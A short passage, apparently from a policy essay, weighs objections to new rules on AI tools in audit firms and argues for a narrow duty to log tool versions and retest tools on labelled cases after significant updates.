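Opponents of new rules can also point out that the FRC did not write its 2026 guidance in response to any quality problems it had found, but this is weak evidence because none of the six British firms had formally measured how their tools affected audit quality. Hood (2026), in *PCAOB's Logothetis*, reports that the head of the American regulator expects AI to strengthen accounting, though he thinks it can do only part of an auditor's job.

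These objections are weaker against a narrow duty to record which version of a tool produced a result and to retest the tool on labelled cases after each significant update. The duty would not require a minimum detection rate, and a firm that already has labelled cases could meet it fairly cheaply. Firms whose suppliers don't tell them when a model has changed would find it hardest to comply, because they would first need that information.
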